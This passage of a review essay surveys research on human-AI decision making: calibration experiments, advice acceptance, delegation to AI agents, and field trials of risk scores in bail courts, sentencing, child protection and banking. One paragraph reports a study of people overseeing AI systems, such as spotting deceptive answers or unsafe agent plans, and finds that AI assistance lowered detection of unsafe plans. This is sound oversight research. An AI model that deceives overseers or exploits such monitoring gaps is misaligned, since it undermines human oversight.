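In every task the pair did better than the person and worse than the advice. Another 8.5 points for paintings would bring the pair to about 84 per cent, still below the advice's 90. Exaggerated confidence makes people follow advice more often, which helps when the advice is better than their own judgment. Always following it would have helped more. The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers, so the experiment tests how people respond to advice rather than what a machine can add.

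Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. They did not study how people adapt over time. A person who noticed the exaggeration might start to discount it, as the manager does in Xu and Dean's model.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez argued that a machine's confidence needs to be aligned with the person's own confidence as well as accurate. If the person and the machine both become more confident that a patient is ill, illness should not become less likely. When this condition fails, someone who sensibly puts more trust in higher confidence may be unable to make the best decisions.

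Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Each round used a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 of them and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. Players gained a point, worth £0.12, for a correct guess and lost one for a wrong guess.

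For one group, the researchers rigged the visible cards. Players tended to see too many black cards when the pile contained more red than the AI's number indicated, and too many red cards when it contained less. They were therefore less confident of red in piles where red was more likely, so their confidence was poorly aligned with the AI's. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw cards rigged in the opposite direction. The AI's confidence was accurate on average for all three groups.

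Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. But the rigging also changed what players knew about the pile, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of alignment from the effect of that knowledge. Splitting the players by whether their first guess was right removes only some of the difference in what they knew.

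A fourth group provides a fairer test. These players saw cards rigged in the same way as the first group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence using data from 302 other players. The adjustment raised the rate of best guesses by 2 percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong among players whose first guess was right (odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour) but weak among those whose first guess was wrong (2.6 to 1).

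All players earned money for guessing the right colour, so the alignment is between the player's confidence and the AI's, not between their objectives. The main tests compare groups of assisted players with one another, not with the AI alone. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows in theory that perfect alignment makes learning the best decision policy more efficient.

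### Accepting advice when mistakes cost more

In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) used probability weighting to model when people accept advice. They asked 404 online workers to judge whether loan applicants would default. Each worker saw 40 applicants, each with a model's prediction and its confidence, and accepted or rejected each prediction. Workers gained 10 points for each correct decision. For each wrong one, 190 of them lost 5 points and the other 214 lost 20. The workers were not told which answers were right.

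In the best-fitting model, a person combines the machine's confidence with their own to get a probability p that the recommendation is correct, then transforms it:

w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A k below 1 gives the inverted-S probability weighting curve of prospect theory, and a k above 1 gives the opposite shape. Wang and colleagues estimated k at 0.63 when the stakes were high and 1.99 when they were low. A combined probability of 70 per cent would therefore be treated as 63 per cent in the first case and 84 per cent in the second. People also relied more on their own judgement when the stakes were high.

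If the shape of the curve depends on the stakes, a bank could not measure a loan officer's weighting once and build it into a joint policy. But the experiment is weak evidence about attitudes to risk, because the workers had no safe option. Accepting and rejecting both risked the same penalty, so the best choice was always the more probable answer, however large the penalty. Weighting the probabilities does not change which answer is best, since w(p) is above one half exactly when p is. In the fitted model, the weighting affects only how consistently people pick the option that looks better.

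Wang and colleagues also had to estimate what each worker would have thought without advice, using answers from 211 other people. Their best models predicted acceptance about as well as an ordinary logistic regression. The experiment does not test complementarity, because they studied acceptance and not the accuracy of the resulting decisions. A follow-up, *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024), modelled several forms of AI assistance and found that people with different cognitive styles respond to them differently.

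### Why people may prefer the less accurate forecaster

The doctor in the infection example gives a rare disaster extra weight, but people judging forecasts seem to treat large errors more leniently. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found across nine studies with 4,820 participants that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, an error of 12 feels worse than an error of 6, but not twice as bad.

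People can prefer a riskier forecaster if each additional degree of error bothers them less than the one before. Suppose a model's forecasts are always off by 5 degrees, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 12 degrees the other half. The model has the lower average error, 5 degrees compared with 6. But if a person's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, their average dissatisfaction is 2.2 with the model and only 1.7 with the human. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less willing to use the best available algorithm where outcomes were harder to predict. In such areas, even the best algorithm is seldom exactly right.

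Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, followed this up with 16 studies of the predictions people make and want. In one of the paper's examples, a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with high numbers more likely. The most likely number is 5, but a model that minimises squared error will predict the mean, 3.2, which can never come up. Participants tended to predict the most likely outcome and to avoid impossible ones, and they preferred models built to do the same. This preference still influenced their choices in the studies that offered financial rewards.

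These results suggest that some rejection of accurate algorithms comes from a difference in objectives, though many researchers have treated it as a mistake. A person can know how accurate the model is and still choose the human forecaster, because the person wants the best chance of being right and the model minimises average error. If the organisation's F is average error, letting staff choose the forecaster will make its results worse. If a near miss is as useless to the organisation as a large error, the staff may be choosing correctly and the developers may have trained the model on the wrong loss.

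The findings also suggest that people don't always care more than machines about large losses. In prospect theory, the weighting curve gives rare disasters extra weight, but the exponent of 0.88 makes people feel large losses less than in proportion to their size. The experiments on forecasts concern only the second effect, and a forecast error of 12 degrees is far less serious than a patient's death. They also tested which forecaster people prefer, so they don't show whether a person and a model forecast better together than either does alone.

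### Taking risks alongside an AI

People may also change their attitude to risk when their partner is a machine. In *Human-AI cooperation makes individuals more risk seeking*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people who cooperated with an AI took more risk than people who cooperated with another person. In two analyses, each with 199 participants, the standardised effects were 0.42 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.29 to 0.55) and 0.34 (roughly 0.21 to 0.47). If the groups were about the same size, these correspond to differences of about 0.8 and 0.7 standard deviations, which are large for a psychology experiment.

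Participants with an AI partner also scored higher on a scale of "perceived agentic responsibility", which statistically explained part of the difference. In the second analysis, the scores helped explain the difference when people learned that they had succeeded, but this effect was close to zero when they learned that they had failed.

These comparisons include nobody who decided alone, so they do not show whether an AI partner makes people bolder or a human partner makes them more cautious. Taking more risk is also not necessarily better or worse. If F is the average payoff, taking more risk could improve the decisions of someone who is usually too careful. The result is more of a problem for methods that combine fixed policies. For example, a hospital that measured a doctor's treatment threshold before introducing a model could not assume that the threshold would stay the same afterwards.

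An AI's prediction can influence people even when they are not working with it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could give up a guaranteed reward because an AI might have predicted their choice. More than 40 per cent treated the AI as able to predict their behaviour. This raised the odds of giving up the guaranteed reward by a factor of 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70) and reduced earnings by 11 to 43 per cent. The effect remained detectable even when the predictions repeatedly failed.

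### Telling an AI agent how much risk to take

When a person delegates a decision completely, the agent needs information about the person's attitude to risk. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested two ways of conveying it. They asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. Both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The agents' choices could determine participants' bonuses, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

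| Information given to the agent | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions written by an AI from those choices | 73% |

The 3-point advantage of choices over instructions was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Two well-chosen examples worked as well as the written instructions. People's difficulty putting their preferences into words seems to explain much of the gap, since instructions Claude wrote from the same choices worked nearly as well as the choices themselves. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" much more often than people did, while people more often wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

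The gap was widest for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. Under one such rule, someone who prefers a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one should not switch when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four violations per person. Each violation lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with examples. An agent therefore has the most trouble representing people whose attitudes to risk fit the standard model least, especially if it relies on what they write.

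People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56 per cent delegated to the better one, which is not significantly different from chance.

Ellis and Huang measured performance against the person's own choices, so the person alone scores 100 per cent by definition and no agent or pair could do better. An agent that copies someone's choices will also copy their mistakes. The experiment measures how much of a person's objective is preserved when they delegate.

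People do not necessarily want an adviser who agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers for each of eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or spend more time with one's children. The researchers used a questionnaire to identify the values each person put first. The most popular adviser argued from those values but recommended the opposite of what they seemed to favour. It received 40 per cent of selections, 10 percentage points more than an adviser that recommended the favoured decision for other reasons, and 8 more than one that matched both the decision and the reasons.

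That preference weakened when participants imagined giving an adviser a task. They rejected all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when the task was only to advise, and 38 per cent when the adviser would act for them. So people may welcome a machine that reaches a different conclusion if they keep the final decision. Park and colleagues measured these preferences, not whether anyone decided better.

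### Scoring people, machines and pairs on the same tasks

Many other experiments have scored the person, the machine and the pair on the same measure. The best-known synthesis, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the person or machine alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). This average covers many tasks and cannot be used to tell whether misread advice or conflicting objectives caused the shortfall.

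Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, propose another reason, which applies even to a perfectly rational person who shares the machine's objective. They may not know how good the AI is and may want a rule that is certain to improve on their own forecasts. Such a rule always exists if the AI's forecasts are known to follow the truth at least somewhat and its errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go the opposite way. Under this rule, the person moves their own forecast slightly in the direction of whatever the AI's forecast adds.

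If the errors tend to go the same way, the rule exists only when

γ < δ × s

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.5 and s is 30 per cent, then γ must be below 0.15. A more accurate person has a smaller s, so for the same δ, γ must be lower for that person to benefit safely. Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated in real forecasting data. Telling a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Their condition also covers only whether the pair beats the person alone, so a pair that meets it could still do worse than the AI alone.

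The errors also overlapped in another experiment, but far from completely. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions resembled tasks in overseeing AI systems, such as recognising a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan. For each question, the researchers compared the most common answer among three people with the answers of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

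The study tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks, completed those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table gives accuracy over all 3,957 questions. The figure for Gemini alone is derived from the paper's other results.

| Source of the answer | Correct |
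|---|---|
| People alone | 62.5% |
| Sonnet alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini alone | 63.4% |
| People helped by Sonnet | 61.7% |
| People helped by Gemini | 64.5% |
| Perfect router between people and Sonnet | 78.0% |
| Perfect router between people and Gemini | 76.6% |

People helped by Sonnet did worse than both Sonnet alone and people alone. People helped by Gemini did 1.1 points better than Gemini alone and 2.0 points better than people alone. That would count as complementarity, but their lead over Gemini is within its margin of error of about 1.2 points. The researchers also caution that the assistance may not have caused the differences between assisted and unassisted people.

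Both kinds of help made people's errors more like the machine's. Without help, people correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but only 20.6 per cent when they saw its suggestions. For Gemini, the figure fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. With help, people did better on the questions that the models got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

Shi and colleagues then tried routing each question to either the people or the model, leaving their answers unchanged. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they chose the routing rule that scored best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Perfect routing would have gained more than ten points. The routers relied on confidence, which was a poor guide to correctness. For a randomly chosen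 pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one 73 per cent of the time, and Gemini's 68 per cent. For people, agreement among the three raters identified the correct answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The study excluded tasks on which a screening model scored 70 per cent or more, so that models would still make many mistakes. This should favour complementarity, because it gives people more model errors to correct. People were more useful partners for a model than a second model was. Their errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with Gemini's (0.60).

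Everyone's score was the percentage of correct answers, so all errors counted equally. On one set of questions, people judged whether an AI agent's detailed plan was safe. Unassisted people recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans, while people helped by Sonnet recognised 81.2 per cent and people helped by Gemini 84.9 per cent. Both assisted groups did better than the unassisted people on the safe plans. An organisation that regards a missed danger as much worse than a false alarm could therefore prefer unassisted people even where help raised overall accuracy. Shi and colleagues did not ask how the raters weighed the two errors, so the shift could reflect a change in caution or a tendency to accept the model's answer.

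## Field evidence from courts and child protection

Judges and child protection workers often see a computed score that predicts one outcome, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. They must also consider things the score leaves out, including fairness, a defendant's age, the seriousness of the charge and whether a child is in immediate danger. Their objective therefore differs from the one the tool was designed for, which was not true in most of the laboratory experiments. Their decisions also have serious consequences.

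Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the research on criminal justice and concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges may be ignoring good advice, correcting bad advice or pursuing a goal that the researchers did not measure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need outcome data, which are often missing, and need to know what the judge was trying to achieve.

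### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, just as a bank's records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge jails 20 of 100 defendants and an algorithm would have jailed a different 20. Scoring the algorithm requires knowing how the judge's 20 would have behaved if released. An estimate based on released defendants with similar records could make the algorithm look better than it is if the judge relied on information outside the records, as the loan officers did with their interviews.

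*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets around part of the problem by using differences in how many people judges release. If cases reach judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and remove the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The method works only for making a lenient judge's decisions stricter, because there are no outcomes for the people that judge jailed.

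Using data from New York City, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Their main measure of "crime" was missed court dates.

### Omitted payoff bias

Those estimates would be misleading if the judges were also pursuing other goals. Omitted payoff bias arises when researchers score people on only one of the outcomes they care about. A choice that serves an unmeasured goal then looks like a mistake.

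Suppose a jail has room for only one of two defendants. A 19-year-old has a 40 per cent chance of committing another offence if released, and a 45-year-old has a 30 per cent chance. If only offences count, the judge should jail the 19-year-old, because jailing the 45-year-old leads to 0.1 more offences on average. But suppose the judge thinks that jail does as much harm to a 19-year-old as 0.35 offences, and as much to a 45-year-old as 0.2. The total harm, from jail and expected offences together, is then 0.65 if the judge jails the younger defendant and 0.60 if the judge jails the older one. A judge who jails the 45-year-old has therefore made the right choice by their own objective.

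Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this bias by checking the algorithm's results on other goals judges might have. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, but judges might also have worried about violence or racial fairness. The algorithm's release decisions reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. The gains also remained when the researchers required the algorithm to reduce racial disparities in jailing.

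This is a strong test for the goals it covers, because if one policy does at least as well as the judges on every goal and better on some, the judges cannot justify their decisions by weighting those goals differently. But the test cannot cover goals the researchers did not think of or could not measure.

### Leniency towards young defendants in Virginia

Judges in Virginia had such a goal when they sentenced young people. The state introduced a risk score for felony sentencing in 2002. The score rates young people as higher risk because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame.

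Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways "suggestive of alternative objectives". They detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration from the tool. A 2019 version of the paper reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. It attributed part of the failure to reduce reoffending to judges' leniency towards young defendants, and reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

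The judges did not fully protect young defendants from the score. According to The Washington Informer, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after the tool was introduced, and that their sentences were 12 per cent longer relative to older defendants'. The result was a compromise between the judges' objective and the score's, but without the benefits of the compromise in the dose example. If the overall objective, F, is public safety, the judges' leniency removed some of the possible gain. If F also includes how much a person is to blame, the score pushed young people's sentences in the wrong direction.

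Stevenson and Doleac argued in 2019 that this conflict may have led earlier studies to overestimate how often judges make prediction errors. The long tradition of leniency supports their view that the judges had a different objective and did not simply misjudge the risk. A state that shares this objective could give judges less reason to depart from the recommendations by including it in them, for example through a higher threshold for defendants under 23.

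### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

A bail judge may overrule an algorithm because the judge wants to release more people or because the judge disagrees about who is dangerous. Only the first reason reflects a different objective. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. If the judge and the algorithm differ only in leniency, the rate of misconduct among released defendants will be the same for both. If the judge's rate is higher, the judge predicts misconduct less accurately than the algorithm, and if it is lower, the judge predicts it more accurately.

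The study covered a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges had long used a risk score. To estimate the missing outcomes, Angelova and colleagues looked at how misconduct changed as more lenient judges released more of the defendants below a given risk score. They then extended that trend to the case where judges released all of them.

When judges overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random. The 10 per cent who did better than the algorithm did so in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90–10 split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

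A judge could match the algorithm's release rate and still pursue other goals, such as favouring young defendants, as Virginia's judges did. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within groups defined by age, race, education and the severity of the charge. They also tried several definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each type by its cost to society, and the results were similar. Leniency towards young people cannot explain a judge's poor results among defendants of the same age, and the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Most of them therefore probably did make worse predictions than the algorithm.

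The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. The difference in their performance seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so the unrecorded information they used must have helped. The worse judges did worse than it, so for them the unrecorded information mostly led to errors. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

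The worse judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a case in which a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to jail other defendants who appeared low-risk, with no detectable change in misconduct. Horowitz and Plonsky described a similar response to recent rare events. A difference in objectives is a poor explanation for the judges' change, because a judge with a constant dread of violence would treat the same defendant alike before and after someone else's arrest.

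The best 10 per cent of judges did better with the algorithm than the algorithm did alone. That meets half of the test for complementarity, but the comparison does not include the same judges working without the algorithm. The comparison also suggests that their advantage came from information and skill. A court that could identify these judges might let them overrule the algorithm more freely than their colleagues, but identifying them would be hard because they had similar demographics, political affiliations and experience to other judges. They differed notably only in being much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

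Outside pressure can also change how judges use an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election, and misconduct hardly changed. These judges may have been protecting themselves from blame, which is not a goal of the algorithm or the law.

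The recommendation itself can have a similar effect. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where overruling advice carries a penalty.

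### A randomised trial of a bail score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge alone, the same judge with a risk score, and the score alone, using data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

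The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to separately score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. The judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

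An error can be a missed risk, in which a defendant gets a signature bond and then misbehaves, or an unnecessary bail, in which the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored each policy by

F = share of missed risks + c × share of unnecessary bails

where c is the cost of an unnecessary bail compared with that of a missed risk. If c is 1, the two errors are equally bad. If c is 0.1, a missed risk is ten times as bad. A lower F is better.

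The researchers could not observe unnecessary bails directly, but they could compare the judge's decisions with and without the assessment. Because assignment was random, the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of those defendants gets either a signature bond, which is correct and visible in the data, or an unnecessary bail. If the assessment leads the judge to give 10 fewer correct signature bonds per 1,000 cases, the judge must also be imposing 10 more unnecessary bails.

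The assessment made little difference. The judge's decisions departed from its recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24 per cent when the judge had. None of the changes in the judge's error rates was statistically significant. The trial therefore provides no evidence of complementarity, since the judge did not clearly do better with the assessment than without it.

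### How the ranking depends on the cost of each error

Because nobody decided cases by the score alone, that comparison depends on the cases in which the judge's decision conflicted with the score. The table shows how often each combination of decision and score occurred when the judge worked without the assessment.

| Judge alone | Recommendation | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 541 |
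| Signature bond | Cash bail | 207 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 94 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 158 |

As a simplified illustration of the method, suppose that 20 per cent of the 207 defendants in the second row missed court, a little above the 18 per cent for the whole sample. Following the score would have prevented about 41 missed risks in this group but added 166 unnecessary bails.

Nobody knows how the 94 defendants in the third row would have behaved on a signature bond. In the best case for the score, all of them would have returned to court, and following the score would have avoided 94 unnecessary bails. Overall, it would have led to 41 fewer missed risks but 72 more unnecessary bails than the judge's decisions. Even then, the judge does better if c is above about 0.58. In the worst case, all 94 would have missed court, and the score would have made more errors of both kinds than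 the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more exact version of this method and allowed for sampling error. They tested values of c from 0.01 to 100.

| Outcome to prevent | Judge alone is better if c is at least | Result for lower values of c |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 | Unclear |
| New violent crime | 0.35 | Unclear |

The score alone was never clearly better. The simplified calculation could show the score to be better only if more than 94 of the 207 defendants the judge released had missed court. Comparing the score alone with the judge using the assessment gave broadly similar results.

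For violent crime, the judge is the better choice unless a violent crime is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary bail. Many people would say that it is, and under their weighting the trial does not show whether the judge or the score is better. For missed court dates, the result is unclear even when the two errors are equally bad. According to the paper's introduction, the score had a significantly higher overall error rate for both outcomes, but the threshold of 1.63 does not support this for missed court dates.

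The judge's advantage also does not show that the judge predicted behaviour more accurately. The tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge working alone imposed it in 25 per cent. The tool may have recommended some unnecessary bail because its formula was strict, which the county could change. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which removed this difference and may be one reason their results were much more favourable to the algorithm. The two studies also used different tools and courts, and the Dane County analysis covered only one judge's decisions.

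Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should see the assessment. With new crime as the outcome, they found that the judge should see it only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. This rule would lower the error rate by only 1 percentage point. They then gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It also chose cash bail unnecessarily much more often than the judge did. They told the model to consider both kinds of risk but not how much weight to give each, so the prompt did not specify c.

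The definition of an error also ignores whether cash bail would prevent misconduct. It counts bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if they would also misbehave on bail. A judge who cares about prevention might release such a defendant on a signature bond, and the analysis would count that decision as a mistake. Measuring prevention would require stronger assumptions, because researchers never see how the same person behaves both with and without bail.

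### Immediate safety and long-term risk

Child protection agencies use similar scores when someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's tool predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The workers were more concerned with whether the child was safe now, and they took this mismatch into account when deciding how much to rely on the score. They also knew things about families that the tool did not take into account. The interviews do not show whether the workers' different objective led to better decisions.

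Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova tested whether workers can recognise bad scores by studying a hotline where a technical fault had caused the tool to show some incorrect ones. Workers' decisions moved closer to the algorithm's after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. Workers' information or skill would explain this better than a different objective, because a general preference for more or fewer investigations would not help them notice the faulty scores.

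### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. They looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of these cases but were free to ignore it.

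The score summarised families' past contact with social services, which workers could already look up. It left out the current allegation because the agency's system could not supply the allegation's text to the algorithm. A child with no history could therefore have a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse, which the law required the agency to investigate.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state. This largely avoids the missing-outcome problem, because hospitals recorded children's visits whether or not workers had investigated their families. Their main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect.

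| Outcome | Change when workers could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined measure of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions for injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to substance abuse or exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | −60% | 0.004 |

The first result is only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The last is much stronger, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, although none of the individual declines was significant.

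The workers seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. The improvement did not come from investigating more families or from concentrating on those with high scores. Children whose families they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than the corresponding children in the control group. When workers did investigate, they were 5 percentage points more likely to find an injury. Notes from the meetings show that teams also mentioned custody, siblings and changes in a family's situation more often when they had the score.

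Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills also suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help, while the score predicted only risk. Thirty per cent of children with the highest score had already been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, so another may have added little.

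### Workers with the score and the score alone

The law did not allow the trial to include a group in which the score alone determined which children were investigated. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, about the share that workers investigated. Where this rule would have led to the same decision the workers made, they used the actual outcomes. If workers had investigated a child who would not have been investigated under the rule, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. For children who would have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of possible benefits.

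The assumption about children whom the rule would have left alone favours the algorithm. Even so, children did slightly better when workers decided with the score than under the algorithm-only rule, unless investigations had an implausibly large benefit. But the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. Their trial supports this conclusion for workers alone, but the evidence that the combination outperformed the algorithm alone is weaker.

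Requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20, the highest risk score, might have helped workers who could not see the score, but would have added much less once they could. Among children with that score whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers had no access to the score, and only 0.1 above when they did.

The trial's fairness results come closest to showing a difference in objectives. The algorithm-only rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for those groups. Gaps in investigation rates were smaller when workers decided with the score than under the algorithm-only rule.

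The score also seems to have corrected a disparity in the workers' own decisions. Without it, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when workers had the score. These estimates are uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children. Differences in harm between more and less disadvantaged groups also appeared to shrink by half or more, but these changes were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding an error in how their software calculated it.

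The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the workers' wider objectives. Grimon and Mills say that workers considered fairness, legal requirements and the likely benefit of an investigation, but they did not measure how much weight workers gave each. The workers also knew the current allegation, and this information could have produced much of the gain even if their objectives had matched the algorithm's. Adding the allegation to the algorithm would help separate these explanations, although Grimon and Mills suspect that withholding some information from the algorithm encouraged workers to rely on their own expertise.

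## Field evidence from companies, banks and hospitals

A company can usually state its overall objective, F, more easily than a court can. A shop wants revenue or profit, and an investor wants a return. A hospital wants to avoid both missed illnesses and false alarms, although it has to decide how much worse one is than the other. Companies can also experiment on their own decisions in ways that few courts would allow. But their employees may pursue something other than F, sometimes without noticing.

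### Bankers who advise with an AI

One of Germany's largest savings banks was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans to strangers. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, used this proposal to test advice from an AI with and without a banker. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. Its predictions were right for 73 per cent of the loans not used in training. The AI recommended a loan whenever investing had a higher expected payoff than not investing, so it was risk-neutral.

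Twenty-seven experienced bankers then judged ten loans each. They made a recommendation, saw the AI's risk estimate, and could change their minds. They had only the same seven facts as the AI, so they could not add private information about the borrowers.

The bankers' objective differed slightly from the AI's, because the researchers paid the bankers for being right about defaults, while the AI compared payoffs. Suppose a loan earns €15 if the borrower repays and loses €60 if not, and the chance of default is 30 per cent. The AI advises against the loan because it would lose €7.50 on average. A banker who is paid for being right recommends it because the borrower will probably repay. Yang and colleagues scored both by how often they were right, which was the bankers' objective but not the AI's.

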